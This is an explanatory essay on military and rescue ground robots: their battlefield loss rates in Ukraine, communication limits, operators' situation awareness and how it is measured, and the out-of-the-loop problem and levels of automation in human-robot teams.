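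There are only scattered reports of robot losses. A robot commander in Ukraine's Khartiia brigade says that robots near the city of Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. He blames mines and first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by watching the drone's camera feed (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots “Persian elephants”*). A company commander in the 92nd Assault Brigade had a much better record in the summer of 2025. He told Small Wars Journal that his company had lost two robots in its last 60 missions, one to an FPV drone and the other to operator error (*The Robot Medics of Ukraine’s Frontline*, 2025). Bidochko reports that only the seventh robot brought back the soldier trapped for 33 days, and that it travelled 64 kilometres to do so.

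| Report | What it counts | Rough loss rate per mission |
|---|---|---|
| 92nd Assault Brigade, 2025 | Two robots lost in 60 missions | 3% |
| Near Kupiansk, earlier | One robot lasts 12 to 15 missions | 7–8% |
| Near Kupiansk, August 2026 | One robot lasts three or four missions | 25–33% |
| Rescue of the trapped soldier | Six robots lost in seven attempts | 86% |

Combining these figures into one loss rate for Ukrainian ground robots would be meaningless. Adding the 92nd's 60 missions to the seven rescue attempts gives a loss rate of 12%, which is four times the rate for the 92nd's missions and one-seventh of the rate for the rescue attempts. The reports cover different places, distances and periods of the war. Time of day also matters, since crews avoid daylight, when drones can easily spot a moving robot.

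The reports also reached the public for different reasons. People tell the story of the trapped soldier because it was extraordinary, and nobody would have written about a robot that fetched a casualty at the first attempt. The 92nd's record is a commander's summary of one small run of missions. If each mission carried the same risk, two losses in 60 would be consistent with a true loss rate from under 1% to about 11%. That range includes the earlier rate near Kupiansk, so the 92nd may have been lucky.

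Even counts of wrecked robots are uncertain. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026, but its General Staff's separate tally had reached only 3,213 since 2022 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). Part of the gap could be robots that survived a hit, as the one near Pokrovsk did.

These numbers cannot be compared with an MTBF of 8 or 20 hours either, because they are based on missions rather than operating hours and do not separate enemy action from breakdowns and operators' errors. They do show that some crews lose robots as a normal part of their work, and that the risk can rise sharply within one brigade's area.

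### Radio and autonomy in difficult terrain

The loss figures don't count dropped links separately, but people who work with the robots often bring them up. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, calls communication the most important and most difficult issue, according to Euromaidan Press' *Problem with Ukraine’s 25,000 combat robots isn’t hardware*. He considers the vehicles themselves fairly simple. Hills, buildings and tree lines interfere with a ground robot's signal much more than with a flying drone's, and a robot that loses its only control channel either stops or goes out of control.

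For a casualty on board, that could be fatal. Small Wars Journal describes crews trying to prevent it by running several links in parallel, including satellite terminals, mobile networks and Wi-Fi meshes, in which each radio relays the others' signals. Two links that each fail on one mission in ten would both fail on only one in a hundred if their failures were unrelated, but often they are related. A robot that drives under a collapsed roof, for example, may lose its satellite, mobile and Wi-Fi signals together. The extra equipment also adds considerably to the cost of a robot that may not last long.

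Vitaliy Goncharuk, a former chairman of Ukraine's AI committee, suggested in the same article that attaching a fibre-optic cable might work better. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains that jamming doesn't affect a cable, but a blast, shrapnel or rough ground can cut it. Red Diamond (2025), a US Army publication, recommends analysing the terrain in detail and pairing ground robots with drones that scout the route. This helps the crew avoid dead spots, but they must also keep the drone flying.

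A robot that could drive itself would depend less on its link to the operator. But according to RAND, autonomy on Ukraine's ground robots has so far tended to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions in the video, rather than driving. *High-Speed, All-Terrain Autonomy* (2026) describes tests in which a full-size military buggy drove itself over rough ground, with a safety driver on board ready to take over. The buggy was given a three-dimensional map of the terrain and obstacles beforehand, and its only sensor during the tests was a unit that combined satellite positioning with motion sensing. A supply robot in Ukraine can't count on an accurate map after shelling, or on satellite positioning under jamming.

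Experience in one kind of terrain doesn't necessarily carry over to another. C4ISRNET's *Near Russian border NATO grapples with ground robots in combat* (2026) reports on an exercise in Latvia where manufacturers, some of them Ukrainian, learned about the difficulties of Baltic forest compared with Ukrainian terrain. An army that buys robots for use in a forest will have to test them there, whatever their record in Ukraine.

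### Will better engineering solve the problem?

A manufacturer could fairly object that ground robots are a young technology. At the Latvian exercise, a representative of the Ukrainian company UGV Laboratory compared their stage of development to that of FPV drones in 2023. If the comparison holds, ground robots will probably improve quickly, and a duty based on today's failures could soon be out of date.

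Good evidence supports the first half of this objection. Engineers found and fixed the fault that ended the 28-day indoor run, and at JET, Staniaszek and colleagues traced no interventions to the core systems that had caused trouble at the test facility. About 95% of Sentry's dives achieved their main goals. Even in the war, one robot armed with a heavy machine gun held an infantry position alone for a month and a half, according to Euromaidan Press.

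When robots become more reliable, however, people tend to send them on harder missions. If engineers triple a robot's mean time between failures and its owners then send it on missions three times as long, its chance of finishing without a failure stays the same. Something like this seems to be happening in Ukraine. Bidochko reports that the 3rd Assault Brigade increased its monthly deliveries by robot from 30 tons to 300 in the year to January 2026. The brigade says that robots now carry out all its battlefield evacuations. In July 2026, a Ukrainian sea drone carried an armed ground robot to a Russian-held spit, where the robot went ashore and opened fire.

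Ukraine sent 28 armed robots against Russian lines without any soldiers, and Russian drones defeated them (Axe, 2026, *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*). Axe expects the defeat to matter little, since Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands and the next attack might get through. That may well be right for the army as a whole, but it doesn't help an operator who has just lost a robot.

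Unlike worn bearings and software bugs, opponents also adapt. The commander near Kupiansk attributes the fall in his robots' lifespan to drones and mines, so a better gearbox would not have prevented it. Jamming-resistant radios and quieter motors might help until the other side responds.

This reply to the objection has limits. It rests mainly on evidence from a few months of one war, and owners don't have to use a better robot for a more dangerous job. The operators of an inspection robot in a fusion reactor can keep giving it the same rounds, and no one is trying to stop the robot. Better engineering should make serious failures rarer in that setting, which would weaken a duty based on frequent failure.

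Even with more reliable robots, operators who run many missions would still face many failures. At October's pace of 30,000 missions a month, Ukrainian operators would face 300 failures a month if robots failed on only one mission in a hundred.

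## Situation awareness when a robot is the operator's eyes

After each of those failures, an operator has to try to work out what went wrong, often using only what the robot sends. Endsley's three levels of awareness (perception, comprehension and projection) still apply, but a remote operator needs them for several things at once. An operator may know where the robot is, for example, without knowing that its battery is nearly flat.

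### Awareness of what?

In *Awareness in Human-Robot Interactions*, Drury, Scholtz and Yanco (2003) distinguished kinds of awareness in a framework that they applied to an urban search-and-rescue contest. The framework covers what people understand about the robots, each other and the progress of the mission, as well as the information robots have about people's commands and other robots' plans.

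Drury, Keyes and Yanco's *LASSOing HRI*, a follow-up from the mid-2000s, deals with one person operating one robot. The researchers had found Endsley's definition too general for analysing what operators got wrong, so they looked separately at the robot's location, activities, surroundings and status (its condition and mode), and at the overall mission. Their definition also includes knowing how certain each piece of information is. An operator who thinks the robot is by the stairs is better off also knowing that they haven't checked since it turned.

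An operator can judge the robot's surroundings correctly and still misunderstand the robot. One participant in their study said, "C'mon, I know I can fit through that hole", when the robot would not go. He may have been right about the gap, but he hadn't realised that the robot was in a mode that made it stop short of obstacles.

For a scout robot in a damaged building near a front line, the kinds of awareness and Endsley's levels fit together like this:

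| Awareness of | Perception | Comprehension | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | It is tilting and its battery is at 20% | It is climbing rubble, which drains the battery quickly | It won't get back unless it turns round now |
| The world through the robot | There is a dark patch on the floor | The patch is a hole | The robot will fall in if it goes another metre |
| The operator's own surroundings | Something is buzzing overhead | It is an enemy drone | The crew will come under attack if it stays |
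| The team's shared picture | A colleague reports a room as searched | They mean the room next door | Nobody will search this one |

The 2003 framework has no category for the operator's own surroundings. This omission matters far more for a crew near the front than in a contest, where nobody attacks the operators. One contest team in 2003 gave its operator goggles that showed the robot's video and turned a camera as he moved his head. He was very successful at driving the robot through tight spaces. A soldier wearing the same goggles might see the robot's surroundings better but not notice someone walking up behind him.

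### How remote sensing degrades each level

Perception suffers first, because a camera shows only part of the scene. A camera with a 60-degree field of view covers a sixth of the circle around the robot, and one metre away it shows a strip only about 1.15 metres wide. Drury, Richer and colleagues studied this restricted view in drones in *Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, and report that people sometimes call it a "soda straw" view.

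A forward-facing camera also misses the ground closest to the robot. On level ground, the distance from the camera to the nearest visible point is:

distance = camera height / tan(angle of the picture's lower edge below horizontal)

If the camera is 30 centimetres up and the lower edge of its picture points 20 degrees down, the operator can't see about the first 80 centimetres of ground. Rivero had this problem in the ravine. Tilting the camera down helps, but then the operator sees less of what is further ahead.

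A weak radio link reduces the detail in each picture, the number of pictures, or both. One robot in a 2002 rescue contest sent a new image only once or twice a second, as Yanco and Drury report in *Rescuing Interfaces*. At one metre a second, such a robot would travel half a metre to a metre between pictures. Delays led another team to use a text-based display instead of its graphical one for much of the contest.

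Comprehension is harder because a flat picture doesn't directly show depth or slope. A driver inside a vehicle would feel it tilt, but the operators described in *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) estimated the steepness of a ramp from subtle visual cues, which took a lot of mental effort.

The operators also had trouble telling why a robot had stopped. They noticed a problem when the video didn't change after they had told the robot to move, or when they heard its motors revving. An unchanging picture could mean that the robot was stuck or that the video had frozen. The sound of the motors helps to tell these apart, but Scholtz and colleagues point out that a real disaster site may be too noisy for operators to hear it.

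After each switch between feeds, the operator also has to work out which way the new camera points and connect its picture with what they remember from the last one. The goggles team had a rear camera, but its operator had to select it by hand even when the robot was reversing.

Projection suffers from every earlier error, and delay makes it harder still. Between the moment the camera takes a picture and the moment a stop command arrives, the robot travels:

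distance = speed × (video delay + reaction time + command delay)

Suppose a robot moves at one metre a second, its pictures arrive half a second late, the operator takes 0.7 seconds to react, and the command takes 0.3 seconds to reach the robot. The robot travels 1.5 metres between capturing a picture and receiving the command. Even if it then stops instantly, it will have reached any hole that the operator first noticed when the picture showed it one metre ahead. The operator has to project forward from the delayed picture just to know where the robot is now.

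### How much effort it takes

Yanco and Drury found in *Where am I?* (2004) that search-and-rescue operators spent an average of 30% of their time doing nothing but trying to gain or keep situation awareness. The operators knew less about what was behind the robot than what was in front of it or beside it, and they didn't use the robot's automatically generated maps. They also had difficulty keeping track when the robot drove itself.

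In *Moonlight in Miami*, Burke (2004) studied five operators during a disaster-response exercise by analysing what they said to their teammates. According to the breakdown in Drury and colleagues' drone paper, 24% of the operators' communications concerned the robot's state, 14% its location and 13% its surroundings, about half in total. Operators spent significantly more time gathering this kind of information than navigating.

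Burke's operators turned to teammates when they couldn't make sense of what the robot showed. Together they compared the robot's view with what they already knew and planned where to search next. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team, whose members need a common understanding of how it works. If so, a display designed for one operator leaves out the teammates that operator relies on.

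One study measured time and the other measured talk, so their percentages aren't estimates of the same quantity. People may also talk most about what puzzles them. Both studies are more than twenty years old, and cameras and mapping software have improved since then, so 30% isn't a reliable figure for a current robot.

The difficulties have persisted. In 2024, the operators at the German chemical plant also needed a colleague's knowledge to understand what their robot was showing them, though one operation isn't enough to calculate a new percentage.

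The LASSO study shows how much depends on the display. Eight people with search-and-rescue experience each drove two similar robots through a mock disaster site, thinking aloud as they looked for victims. One robot's display was built around a three-dimensional map and the other's around video. The researchers checked the operators' remarks against recordings of what the robot was really doing. Converted from percentages into numbers of remarks, the results were:

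| Subject of the remark | Map display: good awareness | Map display: poor awareness | Video display: good awareness | Video display: poor awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 15 | 18 | 13 | 13 |
| Activities | 6 | 3 | 14 | 1 |
| Surroundings | 12 | 21 | 27 | 22 |
| Status | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| Overall mission | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Drury and colleagues conclude that the map display was better for location and status, and the video display for surroundings and activities. Their figures support the claim about video much better than the claim about the map. Operators made slightly more remarks showing that they knew where the robot was with the map than with the video, but also more showing that they didn't. The numbers for status are too small to show which display was better, but with either one, operators were wrong about the robot's status far more often than right.

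Driving could also distract operators from the mission. One participant said he had concentrated so hard on navigating that he lost sight of the job of finding victims.

### Measuring awareness

Researchers can infer an operator's awareness from how well the operator does a task. In their 2006 drone study, Drury and colleagues had 12 people watch simulated video from a drone and mark the positions of lost hunters on a paper map. With plain video, the marks were off by an average of 66 millimetres on a map about 250 millimetres wide. When the display set the video against a background of terrain data, the average error fell to 54 millimetres. These averages depend partly on the researchers' choice to count each unmarked hunter as an error of 125 millimetres.

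Performance measures situation awareness only indirectly, since an operator can do well by luck or badly for some other reason. Three well-known methods question the operator instead. A case from the 2002 contest helps show how they differ. Yanco and Drury report that one team drove its robot for several minutes with the camera off-centre, and nothing on the display showed this.

Suppose a robot's camera points left, where the floor is clear, while a pile of bricks lies straight ahead. The operator sees a sharp, steady picture of an empty floor and feels well informed.

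In the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (**SAGAT**), the experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, blanks the screens, and asks the operator questions such as "What is directly in front of the robot?" The experimenter then compares the answers with the actual state of the simulation to find errors, such as answering "nothing" when there is an obstacle. The questions can cover all three levels of situation awareness. Asking what the robot will hit if it carries on, for example, tests prediction.

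SPAM, the Situation Present Assessment Method, puts questions to the operator while the task continues and the displays stay on. The experimenter records whether each answer is right and how long it takes. The idea is that people needn't memorise everything if they know where to find it. But in this case the display doesn't show the camera's direction, so the operator might give a wrong answer quickly and confidently, and would seem well aware if judged on speed alone.

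**SART**, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks operators to rate themselves. In its short form, they rate their understanding (*U*), the demands on their attention (*D*) and the attention they have available (*S*), each from 1 to 7. The score is:

awareness = U − (D − S)

The scale runs from −5 to 13. An operator who feels sure of the scene and finds the driving easy might give ratings of 6, 2 and 5, for a score of 9. The score is high because the operator doesn't know that the camera is pointing the wrong way.

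Self-ratings can still be useful. In the drone study, participants rated their knowledge of the drone's position 3.9 out of 7 with the terrain display and 2.7 with plain video, and their marks were also more accurate with the terrain display. How aware operators feel also affects what they do next. Operators who know they are lost will stop and look around, while those who wrongly think they know where they are will probably keep driving.

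The other methods have drawbacks too. Nobody can freeze a real fire or battle to ask questions, and questions during a mission take up attention that the operator may need. A question about the camera's direction might also prompt the operator to check it.

Mantua (2023), in *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, reports that military tests commonly require a system to maintain or improve situation awareness but have no single standard method for measuring it. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of earlier reviews, was still comparing the evidence for different measures. A manufacturer that reports its display "improves awareness" should therefore say which kind of awareness it means and how it measured it. If the robot may mislead its operator, the manufacturer needs more evidence than operators' ratings of their own awareness.

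### Is the concept circular?

Critics of the concept, including the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, object that "loss of situation awareness" often explains nothing because the reasoning is circular. For example, an investigator may say that a robot fell into a hole because its operator lost awareness, when the only evidence that the operator lost awareness is that the robot fell.

The study by Scholtz and colleagues is open to this objection. They analysed 12 runs by the top three teams in a 2003 rescue contest and found 52 critical incidents, in which a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or its surroundings. In about half, an obstacle hindered the robot. The researchers attributed every incident to the operator's lack of awareness of the robot or its surroundings.

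But they coded only incidents that turned out badly, and their scheme left little room for explanations other than poor awareness. Each team had one operator, so failures of awareness between people were impossible. The robots didn't act on their own, so they could misinterpret only basic commands. The scheme had no category for an operator who understood the situation but pushed the joystick too far. The incidents are good evidence of where robots got into trouble, but weaker evidence that poor awareness was always the cause.

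Researchers can avoid this circular reasoning by measuring awareness before anyone knows the outcome. If operators who answer awareness questions correctly then drive into fewer holes, awareness helps to explain the difference. It must also be possible for awareness and outcome not to match. *Situation Awareness* (Wickens, 2015), which strongly endorses the concept, distinguishes awareness from decisions and actions. An operator may see a hole and choose to risk it, or miss it and happen to steer round it.

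A second objection is that awareness belongs to the whole system of people and machines. *Broken components versus broken systems* (2015) agrees with Dekker that awareness should not be treated as a faulty part inside a person. But the paper keeps the concept and argues that systems, not people, lose situation awareness. In the off-centre camera case, this view points to the missing indicator rather than the operator. The team added indicators for the camera's direction and zoom the following year.

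In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley reviews several rival models, including distributed awareness, along with the criticisms of her own model, and concludes that the criticisms rest on misunderstandings. She denies that her model is strictly about what is in a person's head. Critics replied that the environment appears in her diagram as little more than an arrow pointing to the person's awareness.

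Both sides have a point about the camera. The operator didn't know which way it faced, and a SAGAT question could have shown that. The cause was the design of the display, which a question to the operator would not have revealed. An argument about designers' duties needs both facts. The operator's own knowledge matters because the operator has to act when the robot gets into trouble, and can't use information that is in the system but never reaches them.

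### Can a robot share awareness?

Shared awareness usually means that two parties understand a situation in a similar way. In *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems*, Humr, Canan and Demir (2024) argue that this takes more than sharing information, because two parties can interpret the same facts differently. For example, a robot's laser might detect a curtain that its software marks as a wall, while an operator watching the video could recognise the curtain and see that the robot can push through it.

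Humr and colleagues conclude that autonomous systems cannot generate shared awareness with people because these systems have too narrow a range of responses for the situations they meet, can't reason about what would have happened otherwise, and have no feedback comparable to pain or pleasure.

The first reason is a matter of degree, since people also meet situations they have no good response to. The second is too strong as a general claim, because route-planning software can already compare the outcomes of several paths before choosing one. The third may matter to whether a robot experiences anything, but an operator facing a hole needs the robot to classify the hole correctly and raise the alarm, which doesn't obviously require the robot to feel pain.

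In a practical sense, a robot can share part of an operator's understanding of a situation. A designer could test this by asking both the operator and the robot's software where the robot is, what the dark patch is, and what will happen if the robot drives on. Matching answers would show that the two agree, but both could be wrong, for example by mistaking a hole for a puddle.

The robots in these studies mostly just supplied pictures and readings, which the operator had to interpret. To do more, a robot would also need some way to track what its operator has noticed. Otherwise it might keep repeating a battery warning that the operator has already seen and never mention that the camera is facing the wrong way.

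## How operators lose awareness when robots work alone

An operator whose robot drives itself may lose track of what it is doing, whereas one who drives by hand may see too little but at least knows the last command they gave. If a self-driving robot stops, its operator may not know where it is, what it was trying to do or how to get it moving again. Researchers call it the out-of-the-loop problem when people recover slowly or poorly from an automation failure after a period of not doing the task themselves. The loop is the cycle of watching, deciding, acting and watching the result.

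### What goes wrong while the operator isn't driving

Suppose a scout robot searches a damaged building by itself while its operator reports to headquarters by radio. After twenty minutes, the robot stops in a corridor. The operator may be slow to recover it for several reasons, which often occur together.

The simplest reason operators lose awareness is that they are attending to something else. Schuster, Jentsch and colleagues (2013) point out in *The Impact of Type and Level of Automation on Situation Awareness* that highly autonomous robots let operators work on separate tasks. The operators can then lack awareness when they have to recover a robot from a failure or an unexpected event.

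Operators can miss problems even when their job is to watch for them. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe two ways this happens. Operators' vigilance can fail after they have been monitoring for a long time, so that they don't attend to a critical event. They can also become complacent, trusting the automation too much, usually because it has worked well so far, and then they detect failures late or not at all.

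Lewis and Sycara (2011) distinguish complacency from automation bias in *Effects of Automation on Situation Awareness in Controlling Robot Teams*. Suppose a robot's map shows a clear corridor, but its video shows rubble. A complacent operator doesn't check the video, or looks at it without noticing the rubble. An operator with automation bias may see the rubble and still approve the route, trusting the map over the video.

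Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance, in research aimed at aircraft cockpits. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in the automation's reliability made no difference. This suggests that complacency is mainly a problem for people who have other work at the same time, like the operator on the radio. Kaber and Endsley, however, consider people ill-suited to monitoring in general. Both views could be right if people can monitor a machine well for a short time but not for a whole shift.

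Watching also involves less thought than doing. In 1995, Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task that an expert system, a program that reproduces a specialist's decisions, had partly or wholly taken over. When the system failed, low awareness was associated with slower decisions. The researchers concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely reason for the loss of awareness. Similarly, car passengers often struggle to retrace a route someone else drove.

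Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 in the 1980s with a gradually failing engine. The autopilot compensated, so the pilot didn't know about the problem until the autopilot could no longer correct for it. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet, recovering only seconds before it would have hit the Pacific. Similarly, a tracked robot could send extra power to a weakening motor, and its operator would see it driving straight until the motor gave out. Someone steering by hand would have noticed that they kept having to correct its course.

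People can also wrongly assume that all is well because an alarm hasn't sounded. In Detroit in 1987, an airliner crashed while taking off with its flaps and slats wrongly set, and all but one of the people on board died. The crew hadn't checked the settings themselves and had relied on an automatic warning, which didn't work.

Finally, operators who rarely drive a robot may forget how to. They lose this skill more slowly than they lose attention, and a better display can't restore it. An operator may understand that the robot is wedged against a door frame but no longer have the skill to back it out.

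### Why more reliable robots can catch operators out

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley describes an automation conundrum: as designers make a system more autonomous, reliable and robust, its operators become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when necessary.

The conundrum does not mean that better robots always leave operators worse off. More reliable robots fail less often, and this may or may not make up for operators missing a larger share of the failures. If reliability is the share of actions that the robot gets right, then:

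unnoticed failures = actions × (1 − reliability) × (1 − share of failures noticed)

With invented numbers, the results for 100 actions are:

| Reliability | Failures | Share noticed | Unnoticed failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 80% | 2 |
| 95% | 5 | 80% | 1 |
| 95% | 5 | 60% | 2 |
| 95% | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 0% | 1 |

Raising a robot's reliability from 90% to 95% halves its failures, from 10 to 5 per 100 tasks. If the operator still notices 80% of them, unnoticed failures also halve, from 2 to 1. But if the operator relaxes and notices only half, unnoticed failures rise from 2 to 2.5. Higher reliability reduces unnoticed failures only if the operator still notices more than 60% of all failures, because doubling the share they miss, from 20% to 40%, cancels the gain.

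A large enough improvement in reliability reduces missed failures however inattentive the operator becomes. Above 98% reliability, the robot fails fewer than twice in 100 actions, so even an operator who notices nothing will miss fewer failures than before. The conundrum therefore does the most harm when a robot is reliable enough for people to stop watching it but still fails fairly often.

An operator who notices a failure must still recover from it. Suppose operators always notice 80% of failures. With the 90% reliable robot, they get enough practice to recover from 90% of the failures they notice, which leaves 2.8 failures per 100 actions that they either miss or can't fix. With the 95% reliable robot, they are out of practice and recover from only half of the failures they notice, which leaves 3. The more reliable robot therefore leads to slightly more harm in this example, even though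 operators notice the same share of failures.

These calculations count all failures as equally bad. If a better robot fails only in strange ways that its designers never foresaw, those failures may be the hardest for an operator to understand.

### What laboratory experiments support

In 2014, researchers combined the results of 18 experiments that compared different amounts of automation in tasks such as process control and aviation. They considered four stages of work, which were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted a task as more automated if the machine did more of the work at a given stage or also took over later stages.

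The original papers seldom reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. They calculated a rank correlation for each experiment, which would be +1 if every increase in automation raised a measure, −1 if every increase lowered it and 0 if there was no consistent direction. The averages were:

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with amount of automation |
|---|---|---|
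| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The results support part of Endsley's claim. More automation tended to help people while it worked and to leave them worse at taking over when it failed. But the experiments compared amounts of automation, and Endsley's claim is also about reliability. A scout robot can become more reliable at the one job it already does without taking over anything new from its operator, and these results don't directly cover that case.

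The evidence on awareness is also weaker than the average suggests. More automation reduced awareness in five of the 11 experiments, showed no effect in four and increased it in two. Some of the measures were indirect. Researchers could count it as a sign of poor awareness when people followed bad advice from the automation or missed something it had missed, which leaves the evidence open to the critics' charge of circular reasoning.

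The researchers thought the greatest risk came when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions. Six experiments crossed that boundary, but only two of them measured how well people took over. The average correlation for taking over was −0.90, which would make sense if choosing for themselves keeps people engaged. With so few experiments, the figure is a reason to investigate the boundary further rather than a precise estimate of its importance.

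Most of the participants were students, and none of the experiments let people experience a first failure during training. Some human-factors researchers also doubt that experiments like these can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think are fundamentally different from simple systems. Unlike students in a laboratory, a nuclear plant's operators have years of training and colleagues to consult.

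### Three sets of experiments with robots

The clearest support for the conundrum comes from one of the 18 experiments, by Huiyang Li, Nadine Sarter, Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens, which was still unpublished in 2014. More automation went with better routine performance, lower workload and lower awareness. All three rank correlations were perfect, which shows that the order was consistent but not how large the differences were. Li, Wickens and colleagues have also published a study of people controlling a simulated robotic arm both in routine runs and when something went wrong, a situation close to that of the crew at Fukushima.

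In the first of Lewis and Sycara's 2011 experiments with simulated rescue robots, 45 people controlled teams of 4, 8 and 12 robots in a building full of rooms and obstacles. One group explored the building and marked the victims they found on a map. Another group only looked for victims, while the robots followed routes that people had driven earlier. The people who didn't have to navigate found more victims, marked their positions more accurately and reported a lower workload.

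Lewis and Sycara treat accurate marking as a sign of good awareness, because to mark a victim an operator has to work out where the robot is, which way it and its camera are facing, and where the victim is in relation to landmarks. By this measure, operators were more aware when they drove less.

In the second experiment, 60 pairs of people each controlled 24 robots, either choosing the routes themselves or leaving the routes to path-planning software. Pairs with the software again found more victims and marked them more accurately, even though the robots covered about the same area. They also took less time to mark a victim after it appeared on camera. But once they had selected the robot that had found the victim, they took longer to mark the victim than the pairs who had planned the routes themselves.

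The researchers suggest that the software shifted operators' awareness from the robots' positions to their video. People who planned routes themselves had to study the map, so they already knew roughly where each robot was and which way it faced. People with the software could spend more time watching the small video pictures and were quicker to spot victims. However, they might be slower to work out where a stuck robot is.

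Automating the cameras had the opposite effect on accuracy. The robots took panoramas at the end of each set of waypoints instead of sending live video, and operators searched the stored pictures when they had time. In a first comparison with four robots, operators with live video found more victims, whether they had to mark a victim within 2 metres of its true position or within 1.5 metres. In a follow-up with 4, 8 and 12 robots, the two groups did about equally well under the 2-metre limit, but operators with panoramas did worse under the 1.5-metre limit.

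Lewis and Sycara interpret this as a loss of awareness. They also offer the simpler explanation that people with live video could drive closer to a victim and judge the distance better. Operators without it may therefore have marked victims less accurately because their pictures were poorer, not because they were passive.

RoboLeader, a program from the US Army Research Laboratory, helps one person manage several robots. In *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2013) had 30 people supervise a simulated convoy of a drone, a ground robot and the crewed vehicle they were supposedly riding in. Participants also watched for armed people and vehicles around the convoy. They did this once with no help, once with RoboLeader keeping the vehicles properly spaced, and once with RoboLeader also proposing route changes for them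 to approve.

The simulation paused five times in each run so that participants could answer questions about the situation. On average, they answered 70.7% correctly without help, 76.0% with help on spacing and 76.7% with help on both. Those differences were too small to rule out chance. But the effect of help depended on how well people had done on a test of spatial orientation. Without help, high scorers answered 84.0% correctly and low scorers only 57.4%. Help from RoboLeader brought the low scorers nearly level with the high scorers, but did not appear to benefit the high scorers.

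Automation can improve awareness for one operator and do nothing for another. The high scorers' ability to spot threats also improved most when RoboLeader handled only the spacing, and declined when it planned routes as well. The exact percentages are uncertain because each group had 15 people and each run had only five questions, but averaging all operators together would have hidden the difference between the groups.

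Neither Lewis and Sycara nor Wright and colleagues measured how well people recovered a robot after its automation failed. Their experiments are therefore good evidence about awareness while automation works but weaker evidence against the conundrum. The operators with path-planning software might have done worse than the others if the software had suddenly stopped.

### What the operator does with the extra attention

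Wright and colleagues also recorded where people looked. When RoboLeader took over some of the work, participants looked at most of the camera views more often and for longer than they did without help. This probably explains why they found 65.3% of the threats when RoboLeader helped with spacing, compared with 54.6% without help.

Operators in these experiments spent their freed attention on another part of the same mission, but the operator reporting to headquarters spends it on something that reveals nothing about the robot. Studies of automated driving show why this matters. A 2014 review found that drivers who used automation while doing things unrelated to driving were less aware of the situation than those driving manually.

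More recent driving research has not settled how people typically use the time. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, note that earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and whether it makes them look away from the road more. The results wouldn't transfer directly to robots anyway, because a car usually stays on a road and its driver sits inside it.

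The amount of automation is therefore a poor guide to awareness unless one also knows which function the machine has taken over and what the operator does instead. Consider three ways to automate the scout robot:

- **Software plans the route while the operator studies the video.** The operator probably knows more about the rooms but less about the robot's position.
- **The robot chooses which pictures to send.** The operator has more time but may no longer be able to judge where things are.
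- **Software does the driving while the operator handles the radio.** The operator may know what headquarters wants but not that the robot has entered a dead end.

Recent research on human-AI teams has mostly looked at questions other than situational awareness. *From testbeds to high-stakes work* (Kargarnovin, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 experimental studies published between 2015 and 2025. Of these, 24 were mainly about performance and eight were mainly about autonomy, including who controls what. The review's summary list names situational awareness as a subject of only one study, an emergency-response experiment from 2021. Other studies may have measured it under a different heading, since the review counts shared understanding as part of teamwork.

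The review reports that people in simulated rescues tended to let the robot work autonomously more often as they became familiar with it. Single-session experiments can easily miss this change. If field operators do the same, a robot's effect on awareness may look better in the first week than a year later, so designers would need to test people who already rely on the robot.

### Would a middle level of automation help?

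If full automation leaves people out of the loop and manual control overloads them, an obvious remedy is something in between. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), by Endsley and Kaber, presents intermediate levels as a way of keeping operators involved. Their scheme has ten levels and splits a task into monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. Six of the levels are:

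| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

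With batch processing, the scout's operator would decide to search the north corridor, and the robot would drive there. With a rigid system, the robot would offer two routes, and the operator would have to pick one.

In their 1997 paper, Kaber and Endsley tested all ten levels of automation on 30 students. Coloured boxes moved towards the centre of a screen, and the students had to eliminate them before they arrived. There were too many to eliminate, so the students needed a strategy. In some trials, the automation handed control back to the students three times for a minute each. In others, the screen froze while they answered questions about the situation.

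The students dealt with the most boxes at low intermediate levels of automation, where they made the plans and the computer helped carry them out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer developed strategies together. The most boxes reached the centre under manual control. These results favour having the machine carry out a person's plans, at least in tasks where the computer can act faster than a student.

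The findings on awareness are less consistent. Endsley and Kiris found that people stayed more aware and took over better at a middle level of automation. But in the 1999 experiment, awareness and workload generally rose with the amount of automation, and performance after a takeover hardly changed.

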